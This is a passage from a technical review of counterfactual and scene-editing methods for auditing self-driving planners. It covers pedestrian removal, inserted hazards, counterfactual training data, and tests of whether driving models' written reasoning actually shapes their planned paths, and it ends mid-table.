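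The retraining also did not fully remove the cue, because the descriptions still contained the car's past positions, from which a planner can work out its sideways speed. In the training example with a stated speed of 3.49 km/h, the car moved 0.38 metres sideways in the last 0.4 seconds, which is 3.42 km/h. The retrained planner may have learned to use the positions instead, which would explain why its F1 score barely fell. Running DRIV-EX again on this planner might not reveal this, because past positions are not among the items Cardiel and colleagues counted.

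Removing all speeds and accelerations had a larger effect, reducing collisions by 122, or 16%. But this version also lost the car's forward speed and acceleration, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing sideways speed. Its error along the road nearly doubled, which is a serious problem for a vehicle that has to keep its distance from others.

The collision count is hard to interpret. In 809 of the 24,000 scenes, the recorded driver's manoeuvre counts as dangerous, because the test assumes that all vehicles keep their velocity. The original planner also chose a dangerous manoeuvre in 734 of these scenes. If the table uses the same test, nearly all of its 753 collisions come from scenes where the human driver's manoeuvre counts as dangerous too. A planner that predicts human drivers less accurately could therefore have fewer collisions without taking more account of traffic.

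The 75 scenes that DRIV-EX audited cannot account for the improvement, because the original planner had no collisions in them. Its sensitivity to sideways speed may have caused collisions in other scenes, but the totals don't show this. A more direct test would give all three planners the same scenes with a drift towards an occupied lane and count how many plans end in a collision. The existing results show that the planner reacts to sideways speed, sometimes dangerously, but do little to confirm that this causes many of its collisions or that removing the number fixes the problem.

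### Training on counterfactuals

Another way to repair a model is to keep the cue in the input and change what the model learns from it. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation does this by adding counterfactual images to the training data. For the brake-light model, one such image would show a red light and a car whose brake lights have been erased. Its correct label is still "stop", so the new model would learn not to go just because it sees no brake lights.

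In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) use the opposite labels. They start with an ordinary classifier and alter its training images until it assigns them randomly chosen classes. They keep the changes small, limit them to few pixels and favour images that resemble real examples of the new class. They then train a second network on the altered images, with the new classes as labels. If they alter a photograph of a land bird until the classifier labels it "water bird", the second network learns to call it a water bird, although most of the picture is unchanged.

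Choosing the answers at random makes the label independent of the original picture. Water backgrounds, for example, become equally common under both labels. Only the alterations still predict the label, so the second network has to learn from them.

Sadiku and colleagues tested the method on WaterBirds, an image dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The hardest group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images. All the networks below classified unaltered test photographs.

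| Training images | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial examples (two types) | 86.0–86.1% | 56.6–61.7% |
| Counterfactuals without the realism requirement | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Plausible counterfactuals raised accuracy in the worst group by 11 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by about one point. The other altered images did not help, which suggests that it matters to keep the changes few and realistic. Sadiku and colleagues also report that plausible counterfactuals worked better than adversarial examples on a second collection, where big dogs usually appear outdoors and small dogs indoors, but they claim an advantage over ordinary training only for the bird images.

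They leave a theoretical explanation to future work, and the method may not always help. If the original classifier relies on a spurious cue, the easiest way to flip its answer may be to change that cue. For the brake-light model, the search would erase the brake lights at a red light and label the image "go". A new model trained on many such images would learn the original fault. The alterations to the bird images apparently contained enough information about the birds themselves to avoid this.

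Sadiku and colleagues tested the effect on spurious correlations only with animal photographs. A planner would be harder to repair because its training examples need a path as well as a label. To correct the planner's reaction to sideways speed, developers could add descriptions of a car drifting towards an occupied lane. Each description would need a path back to the middle of the lane, which someone would have to compute or take from a simulator because the original recording doesn't contain one.

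## Tests of released planners on edited road scenes

Most of the methods so far search for an edit that changes a model's decision. An auditor can also choose the edit in advance, such as removing a pedestrian, and measure how far the planned path moves. This requires only the planner's outputs, as with the instructed edits described earlier. An unchanged path is also informative. If a planned path leads through a pedestrian and removing the pedestrian doesn't change it, the planner is ignoring someone it should avoid.

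### Removing road users from recorded scenes

Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, trained a model to predict from one-second camera clips whether a human driver would stop or go. When it predicted "stop", they removed each vehicle and pedestrian in turn and ran the model again. They took the cause of the stop to be the road user whose removal most raised the model's confidence in "go".

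They compared the results with the causes that annotators marked in a Honda collection of recorded drives. The accuracy figures below also depend on how closely the two outlines of the road user overlap. The rival method first uses the model's attention map to discard unlikely candidates.

| Reason for stopping or swerving | Random choice | Attention, then removal | Removal of each road user |
|---|---|---|---|
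| Crossing vehicle | 15.1% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1% | 21.5% | 27.0% |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4% | 34.6% | 39.8% |
| Congestion | 5.5% | 62.7% | 81.0% |

If an answer in this test is wrong, either the method misidentified what the model relied on, or the model is at fault because it relied on something other than what stopped the human driver.

The result also depended on how a road user was removed. In one scene, a group of pedestrians blocked the road, so the car should have stopped even with one of them gone. But when the team masked any one of them inside the network, the model became much more confident in "go". The team suspected that masking also weakened the signal from neighbouring pedestrians. The effect was smaller when they painted the person out of the image instead.

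In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) removed irrelevant road users from the inputs of models that forecast a self-driving car's path. The inputs are a map and a list of nearby road users' positions, so deleting someone leaves no visual traces. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user that might influence the driver. Road users whom nobody marked, 87% on average, counted as irrelevant.

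Each model predicts six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error in a scene, up or down, by an average of 0.07 to 0.23 metres, or 25% to 38% of the original error. The average error of one model, MultiPath++, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres across all scenes, because decreases in 43% of scenes offset much of the increase elsewhere.

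The models distinguished between relevant and irrelevant road users. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 metres. But irrelevant road users are so numerous that deleting all of them changed the error by 0.131 metres, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models may infer where the road is from other cars instead of from the map. Alternatively, nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data, and the models may be reacting to the emptiness rather than to the loss of any particular car. Training one model with stationary road users deleted at random reduced the change per scene from 0.226 to 0.183 metres.

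*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) objects that people labelled the road users one by one, whereas the test removes them in groups, and removing a group can have effects that removing any one road user does not. In a queue of five cars, for example, the labellers were not expected to mark more than the nearest. If the test deletes the other four, the remaining car brakes for no visible reason, and a model might reasonably change its forecast.

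### Two edits to the same frame

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on six planners that use camera images and have public weights. Three of them, LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2, are conventional end-to-end planners. The others, SimLingo, AutoVLA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, are vision-language-action models. Each planner received three versions of a frame: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one darkened to resemble night.

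To remove a pedestrian, the researchers used one model to trace the person's outline and another to fill the gap with plausible background. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses laser measurements, so they deleted those that fell on the pedestrian. For the night version, they reduced brightness and colour, then added a blue tint and noise. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed, and in 89.9% of the darkened ones.

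The planners' responses are summarised by two displacements. The faithfulness displacement, F, is the average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian, over the next 2.5 seconds. The interference displacement, I, is the average distance between the original plan and the plan for the darkened image. The ratio of the two, averaged over many frames, is

causal faithfulness ratio = average F / average I

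In an invented example, the car drives straight ahead and each plan gives its distance from the starting point.

| Time | Original | Pedestrian removed | Darkened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 m | 4.2 m | 4.8 m |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 m | 6.4 m | 7.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 8.0 m | 8.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Average distance from the original plan | | F = 0.3 m | I = 1.0 m |

The ratio is 0.3. This planner drives slightly more slowly because of the pedestrian, but darkness speeds it up by much more.

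F measures how far a plan moves but not the direction, so a planner that swerved towards pedestrians would have a large F. The researchers therefore counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least 0.5 metres and its average clearance from the pedestrian grew by at least 0.5 metres. When they had a plan for the darkened image, they also required F to exceed I.

### Five tests

The first test, exposure, divides the length of the planned path by the distance the human drove. A value of 0.5 means the planned path is half as long as the human's.

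Hazard sensitivity measures how much safer the plan becomes when the planner can see the pedestrian. It uses only cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within 1 metre of where that person actually walked. The score is

(change in A + change in C + change in T + tanh(change in S)) / 4

where each change is the value for the original plan minus the value for the plan without the pedestrian. A is 1 if the plan avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. C is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range from 0 to 1. T is the time until the car first comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian, as a fraction of 2.5 seconds. S is the average clearance in metres, and the function tanh keeps its contribution between −1 and 1.

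Suppose the plan made without the pedestrian comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian after 1.0 second and then hits them. With the pedestrian visible, the plan comes within 1 metre after 1.5 seconds, passes 0.5 metres away, and leaves 0.5 metres more clearance on average. The score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.46) / 4 = 0.54.

The scaling test uses a rank correlation to check whether this benefit grows with the danger, measured by how hard the car would have to brake. The correlation should be positive. Specificity is measured on pedestrians who require no reaction. It equals 1 if removing such a pedestrian leaves the plan unchanged, and 0.37 if the plan moves by 0.5 metres. The lighting test uses the causal faithfulness ratio, which should be well above 1 if a planner responds to pedestrians but not to darkness.

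### Plans that barely react to pedestrians

The table shows the results on nuScenes frames from Boston and Singapore. The last column gives the share of plans that would hit the pedestrian when the planner's speed input is 8 metres per second, first with the pedestrian visible and then with the pedestrian removed from the image.

| Planner | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio | Collisions |
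|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |

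The planners' paths were little safer when the pedestrian was visible, and SimLingo and AutoVLA collided slightly more often. The human driver's path, tested in place of the planner's, had a hazard sensitivity of 0.57, far above any planner's score. Removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the image did.

Yang and colleagues conclude that collisions depend on how long a planner's path is, not on what it perceives. DiffusionDrive, for instance, looks safe because its short plans often end before they reach the pedestrian. It might lose that protection if further training lengthened its plans. Path length doesn't explain every difference between planners, though, since Alpamayo 1.5 plans slightly longer paths than AutoVLA but had about a third as many collisions.

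The researchers also tested the planners on 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so a plan that didn't change was usually correct. To create cases that required a reaction, they ran each scene again with the speed input set to 4 and to 8 metres per second. In 787 of the resulting 4,428 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. The response was real avoidance in only 15 of those 787 cases (1.9%).

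The median change in clearance was at most 0.03 metres for every planner, so the 0.5-metre thresholds are not the main reason for this low figure. Even at the recorded speeds, plans that moved were about as likely to reduce the clearance as to increase it. SimLingo's plans moved towards the pedestrian in 32 scenes and away in 13.

### How much weight the 1.9% can bear

The "within 1 metre" criterion includes near passes as well as collisions, and some drivers would see no need to react to a pedestrian 90 centimetres away. The rate of real avoidance might be higher if only head-on cases counted.

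The invented speeds are a more serious problem. Only 53 of the 787 cases, and one of the 15 avoidances, use the cars' real speeds. A planner that receives a single image has no input that would contradict a false speed. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 also use earlier frames, and if these were filmed from a stationary car while the speed input is 8 metres per second, the planner's response is hard to interpret. The 787 cases are also not independent, because one scene can contribute up to 18 of them.

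The test is open-loop, so a planner that would brake half a second later receives no credit. But a car moving at 8 metres per second travels 4 metres in that time, and many of the pedestrians in the nuScenes frames were only 5 to 12 metres away.

Errors in the edits seem too small to explain the result. Traces of the pedestrian remained detectable in 8.5% of the edited images, which could make a planner's reaction look weaker than it is. The filled-in background might itself move the plan, but pasting such patches onto empty road had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. The researchers edited only the front camera image, but they used only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

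### Darkness as a comparison

Yang and colleagues treat darkness as irrelevant to the correct plan, but a careful driver slows down at night because it is harder to see. A planner that did the same would have a large I and therefore a low ratio, so the test would count its caution as a fault. This may partly apply to DiffusionDriveV2, which planned to drive 8% more slowly in the dark and kept 0.15 metres further from the pedestrian.

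In the dark, DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive 37%, 16% and 12% faster and passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian, so caution can't explain their results. The average speed hardly changed for AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5.

The two edits also differ greatly in size, since darkening alters every pixel and removing a pedestrian alters only a small patch. The darkened images may also be unlike anything in the training data, because a real street at night has headlights and lit windows. In about a tenth of them, the detector no longer found the pedestrian, so the measured effect of darkening (I) may include some of the effect of not detecting the person. When the researchers used only edits that the detector confirmed, the ratios rose to between 0.30 and 0.64, still below 1.

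A ratio below 1 therefore shows only that the planners are sensitive to a strong change in appearance. The evidence that they ignore pedestrians comes from hazard sensitivity and the avoidance count at the invented speeds, neither of which uses the darkened images.

### What carries over to another city

To check how well the standard scores predict behaviour near pedestrians, the researchers measured how often each planner's path stayed at least 1.5 seconds from a close approach to a pedestrian in the Singapore scenes. This rate had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with NAVSIM's score and 0.43 with path error on nuScenes. AutoVLA ranked first and DiffusionDriveV2 third on NAVSIM's score over all 783 Singapore scenes, but they ranked fifth and last on the 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path.

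Specificity in Boston predicted the Singapore ranking much better, with a correlation of 0.83. But a simple count of collisions with pedestrians on nuScenes reached 0.81 without edited images. The advantage of the edits is that they help explain why a planner does well or badly. All these correlations are based on six planners, and the researchers chose not to test their statistical significance.

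The researchers also fixed seven predictions after analysing the Boston frames and before calculating any results for Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four of them held for the five planners that were eligible:

- Darkening moved every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did.
- The planners' order on exposure was nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- Their order on specificity was similar, with a correlation of exactly 0.60, the lowest value that counted as a success.
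- SimLingo collided most often, at nearly the same rate whether or not it could see the pedestrian.

The third result is weak because 17.5% of random orders of five planners would reach 0.60, although the prediction also required SimLingo to come last. One failed prediction was that hazard sensitivity would clearly stay below 0.15 for every planner. Another was that individual scores would mostly remain within the ranges measured in Boston. The last was about how the effects of the two edits relate, and the result was the opposite of the prediction. An auditor can therefore expect some rankings to hold in a new city, but not exact scores.

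### Adding a hazard to the road

Removing pedestrians limits a test to people who were already in the recordings. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) instead placed a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car directly in the path that the recorded car went on to drive. They rendered each object from a 3D model into every relevant camera view and earlier frame, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow.

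The car would reach the object after 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. If it is travelling at speed v and has t seconds left, the distance is vt, and stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of

v² / (2 × vt) = v / (2t)

At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second) with 2 seconds left, the required deceleration is 2.1 m/s², which is ordinary braking. With half a second left, it is 8.3 m/s², slightly more than the 8 m/s² that the researchers take as a car's braking limit on a dry road.

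They scored two plans against the inserted object, one made with the object in view and one made from the original images. The second plan's score is what the planner would get if it ignored the object. For objects 2 seconds away, the table shows how many percentage points higher the share of safe plans was when the planner could see the object. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which are planners built on networks that generate video.

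| Planner | Recordings | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
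| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |

AutoVLA hardly reacted in the study by Theodoridis and colleagues or in the earlier one by Yang and colleagues. Alpamayo 1.5 showed almost no hazard sensitivity in the earlier study but clearly reacted to inserted objects in the later one. One likely reason is the camera set-up. It reacted much more strongly to pedestrians on NVIDIA's own recordings, which resemble its training data, than on NAVSIM's, where it had fewer cameras and longer gaps between frames. Another likely reason is that Theodoridis and colleagues looked 4 seconds ahead instead of 2.5, so they also counted later braking. Even in Alpamayo 1.5's best case, 62% of its plans remained unsafe.

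The planners may have treated the inserted objects as visual errors. An independent detector found 99.3% of the objects, but that does not prove that the planners detected them. The researchers therefore also used 308 unedited images, in which pasted objects could not cause a failure. Each image showed a real vehicle standing 5 to 15 metres ahead, and the researchers changed only the speed input so that the car seemed to be driving towards it. They limited this test to ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which use a single frame, because a changed speed could contradict earlier images. With 1.5 seconds left before a collision, at most 1% of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough. With 2 seconds left, 23% to 29% were safe.

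Training for higher benchmark scores seemed to make the problem worse. ReCogDrive has public weights from each of three training stages, and its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 across them. At speeds below 20 km/h, the benefit of seeing an inserted car fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The part of the network that outputs the path also changed between the first two stages, which may explain some of the first drop.

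### Training a planner to brake

Edited scenes can also supply training examples that ordinary recordings lack. Theodoridis and colleagues took ReCogDrive after its second training stage and inserted objects into 1,957 training scenes, producing 11,742 dangerous examples. The recorded path was no longer safe in these examples, so they computed a new one in which the car followed the same line but braked steadily to stop 1 metre before the object, or braked as hard as possible if it could not stop in time.

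The planner could have learned to brake for any trace of editing, which would be a new spurious correlation. The researchers therefore made 11,742 more examples with the same objects placed beside the path and kept the recorded driving as the right answer. Unedited scenes made up the remaining third of the training examples.

After this brief training, seeing an inserted object raised the share of safe plans by an average of 41.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before. The NAVSIM score barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. For standing animals, which were absent from the new examples, the gain was 28.1 points. In the unedited images with a stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. This is the best evidence that the planner did not just learn to detect pasted objects, although nearly half of its plans in those scenes were still unsafe.

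### Hazards drawn by an image editor

*ReactBench-AD* covers only three kinds of object. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds 21 kinds of hazard, including collapsed road surfaces and blocked lanes, to nuScenes scenes using an image editor that follows written instructions. A model that interprets images approved 3,181 of the edits, and people accepted 163 of the 168 approved edits they checked.

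Across seven planners, between 78% and 92% of the plans entered the hazard area. The edits still moved the plans by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, so the planners did not necessarily ignore the hazards. Some of that movement may be a response to unintended changes elsewhere in the image. Distinguishing a weak reaction from none also requires knowing how often plans made from the original images crossed the same area, as in the comparison by Theodoridis and colleagues.

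### Reconstructed streets

Another approach is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and add road users to it. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small translucent blobs, which a computer can render from any camera position.

In *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 88 nuScenes scenes and added pedestrians who move into the car's way. They based the pedestrians' movements on real conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians in traffic videos. The average overall score of seven planners fell from 88.8 to 47.4.

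The fall looks larger than the change in collisions. The average no-collision score dropped by only 12.9 points, from about 97 to 84. Route completion dropped by 36.6 points because the researchers end a route as soon as a collision is less than half a second away. The test is also open-loop, so braking earlier can't prevent a route from ending this way.

A closed-loop simulator such as *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem. In this simulator, UniAD's driving score fell from 0.725 in easy scenes to 0.195 in the most extreme ones, and VAD's fell from 0.680 to 0.120. The harder scenes combined denser traffic, worse light and more aggressive drivers, so the drops can't be attributed to any one of these.

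Reconstructing a scene can also change a planner's behaviour, even without any edits. UniAD's average path error was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 on images from *DecoupleGS*, and 0.94 to 1.15 on images from three other simulators. The right comparison for an edited reconstruction is therefore an unedited reconstruction, as with STEEX's redrawn scenes.

*DecoupleGS* mainly handles rigid objects such as cars. Pedestrians are harder because their bodies change shape as they move. In *Zero-shot Instance-decomposed 3D Gaussian Splatting using a Parametric Body Model for Pedestrians*, Rafidashti, Fatemi and Hammarstrand (2026) fit a movable body model to each recorded pedestrian, so a person's pose can be changed while their route stays the same.

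### Objects that should not matter

A planner that braked for everything would do well in most of these insertion tests. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, includes objects that call for no reaction and pairs each route with a version without them. These objects include a bus stop or advertisement with a picture of a walking child or a red light, and a crowd standing on the pavement. CARLA's standard routes include pedestrians only when they matter to the situation, so a planner trained on them may learn to react strongly whenever it sees a pedestrian.

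*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a simulator planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, so an auditor can add or move a pedestrian by changing a few numbers. This avoids image-editing errors, but it can't show whether a camera-based planner would notice the pedestrian.

### Access, cost and safety standards

Testing a planner on a fixed edit takes little compute. Yang and colleagues needed only three plans for a nuScenes frame at a given speed, compared with the 100 steps of a STEEX search. They also used ready-made models to trace and erase pedestrians, so they did not have to train a generator. Preparing good edits can still be laborious. *ReactBench-AD*, for example, relies on camera calibration and laser scans to place its objects correctly.

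The number of frames required depends on the question. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 14 frames were enough to show that darkening moved each planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. For the four planners whose path lengths differed clearly from the human's, 51 frames were enough to confirm the difference. Hazard sensitivity matters most for safety, but showing that a planner had any would have taken between 57 and 1,326 frames for most of the planners, because few scenes required a reaction.

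Searches are still needed alongside fixed edits, because none of the edits in these studies would have uncovered the apparent response to green gleams on buildings that STEEX found.

Liu and colleagues offer their benchmark to regulators and independent testing agencies for use before cars go on the road. Atakishiyev and colleagues list two international standards relevant to automated driving. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in production cars, and ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". Tests on edited scenes fit ISO 21448 more closely, because a planner can fail to respond to a pedestrian even when every component is working as designed.

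## Driving models that state their own reasons

Many newer planners generate a short explanation before they output a path, such as "slowing down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". If these explanations were reliable, an auditor could read them instead of editing scenes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) divides this reliability into two conditions. The path has to depend on the content of the explanation, and the explanation has to identify what actually caused the manoeuvre.

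Neither condition holds automatically. Training usually rewards a model for producing text that resembles reference explanations and a path that resembles the human driver's, so the model can do well on both without connecting them. For example, the motorway planner that DRIV-EX examined described the lane to its right as blocked and then planned to move into it.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

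An auditor's counterfactual is a changed input, such as the same scene with a pedestrian removed. In research on planners that use language, "counterfactual reasoning" usually means text that a model generates about an alternative, such as what would happen if the car accelerated, while the input stays the same. Even if the text is right about traffic, it doesn't show what the model's decision depends on.

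In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee use "counterfactual" more narrowly, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A counterfactual question is about something that already happened, such as whether an accident would still have occurred if the pedestrian had obeyed the signal. Asking what would happen if the car braked now is a question about an intervention. By this definition, most "counterfactual reasoning" in driving models is about interventions.

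### Models trained to imagine alternatives

A recorded drive shows a model one safe path but not why other paths would have been unsafe. To supply this information, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *OmniDrive*, simulated manoeuvres such as accelerating or turning left in nuScenes scenes, and used a checklist to detect collisions, red-light violations and departures from the road. GPT-4 then turned the results into questions and answers. In one example, the question is what could happen if the car accelerated and turned left, and the answer is a warning about oncoming traffic.

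They trained the same planner with and without these questions, withholding the car's speed and other data about its motion. The questions lowered the collision rate from 3.22% to 1.90% and the curb collision rate from 3.90% to 3.29%. Adding them to the training data also raised the score on DriveLM, a benchmark of questions about driving scenes, from 0.53 to 0.56. But a general collection of questions about images raised it to 0.57, so this gain may have little to do with imagining alternatives. When the trained model answered that a manoeuvre would cause a collision, it was right only 34.3% of the time.

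Manalu and colleagues point out that the part of OmniDrive that outputs the path does not use the written reasoning. The lower collision rate therefore suggests that the questions are useful training material, but not that the model drives better because it reasons first.

The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) first writes a plan in words, such as "accelerate" or "left lane change", with a time span for each action. It can then write a paragraph about what is wrong with the plan, revise the plan, and output a path that follows the revised version.

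To teach the model to do this, the researchers ran an earlier version twice on each training scene, once with its own plan in words and once with the correct plan, derived from the human driver's path. They selected scenes where the correct plan led to a better path and the model's own path was off by more than half a metre. A larger language model then wrote an explanation of what was wrong with the original plan. The finished model reasons only when it predicts that reasoning is needed, which happened in about 15% of test scenes.

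On NVIDIA's private recordings, this approach lowered path error by up to 17.6% and collisions by up to 20.5% compared with a model that outputs only a path. Part of the gain comes from planning in words, since path error fell by a smaller 9% compared with a model that writes a plan but never criticises it. The table shows results for different versions of the reasoning. Each model proposes six paths per scene, and the errors are in metres.

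| Version | Error of the best path | Average error of all six |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan, no reasoning | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with extra training on the difficult scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasons when it chooses | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Counterfactual VLA, reasoning switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced to reason every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

The best path improved from 0.841 to 0.765. With the reasoning switched off, it still improved to 0.790, about two thirds of the full gain. Extra training on the same difficult scenes without any reasoning text achieved nearly the same result. Reasoning while driving accounts for the remaining third. However, the model did better on the average of all six paths with its reasoning switched off.

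The experiment shows that the path follows the written plan. When Peng and colleagues gave the correct written plan to the model without reasoning, the error of its best path fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. The paragraph of criticism affects the path less, because it acts mainly by changing the plan.

### Training with and without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasoning helps by removing it from the training data. They assembled about 50,000 driving scenes and had GPT-4.1 explain each human driver's path. They trained versions of several models without the explanations, the images, or the text that describes the car's motion and route.

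Removing the reasoning had little effect on the planning scores, but removing the text about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. A model given only this text, with no images or reasoning, matched or beat the full version. This resembles the result for Ego-MLP, the planner without cameras that had the lowest path error on nuScenes. Further training that rewarded accurate paths and properly formatted reasoning did not substantially restore the plan's dependence on the reasoning. The researchers conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not produce the plan.

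Manalu and colleagues object that this compares separately trained models. A model might use its explanations to plan even if another model, trained without them, might learn to plan equally well in another way. To find out whether a particular model's path depends on its text, one has to change the text while keeping the model and the scene the same.

### Editing the reasons of a fixed model

Manalu and colleagues did this with four vision-language-action models. They let each model write its reasoning, altered the text, and had the model continue from the altered version to a path. The alterations were:

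- deleting the text;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- inserting the decision from a different scene;
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right";
- negating the decision with a fixed template, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

A model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. For each scene the researchers therefore also paraphrased the reasoning, and calculated

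effect = path shift after the edit − path shift after the paraphrase

For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres. ORION's results come from DriveLM and the others from NVIDIA's recordings.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
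| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with the wrong meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Its largest response was only 19.5% of the shift from blanking the cameras, although the text edit that caused it had moved the car about 2.1 metres by the end of the path.

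A small shift is hard to interpret, because a good planner should sometimes ignore false text. If the reasoning is edited to "the way is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian on the crosswalk, following the text would be dangerous. Edits that fit the scene would be a better test. On an empty road, for example, keeping speed and slowing down slightly are both safe, so a planner that uses its reasoning could follow either instruction.

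Blanking the cameras is also an extreme comparison, since it removes everything the model can see. The percentages therefore don't divide a decision into a part due to the text and a part due to the images. Comparing models is more informative. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 have the same design, but Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It responded more consistently to the meaning of its reasoning, which suggests that training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its driving.

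### Descriptions that match and causes that don't

The researchers also checked whether the unedited text described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the path ended on the described side in 71 of 155 scenes from NVIDIA's recordings, which is no better than chance.

AutoVLA's text therefore predicts the path well but has little influence on it. This can happen if the text and the path both follow from the same inputs, such as an instruction to turn left. A passenger could usually tell from the text where the car was about to go, but might learn nothing about what made it go there.

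The test may make Alpamayo 1.5 look worse than it is. It determines direction from the side on which the path ends, but this model often describes small movements within its lane. If the car nudges right around a truck and the road then bends left, the path can end on the left even though the text was correct. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would avoid this problem.

To test the second condition, that the text names the real cause, Manalu and colleagues erased the object each model had named as its reason and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, so the text depends on the images. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

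### A shift towards stopping

Oh and Lee studied how counterfactual reasoning, in the stricter, backward-looking sense, affects decisions. Using dashcam videos of accidents and ordinary driving, they trained five open models to describe each scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. A second version of each model also had to write a what-if question and its answer before deciding. The table shows how often the two largest models chose correctly, without and with this step.

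| Correct decision | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | VideoLLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|
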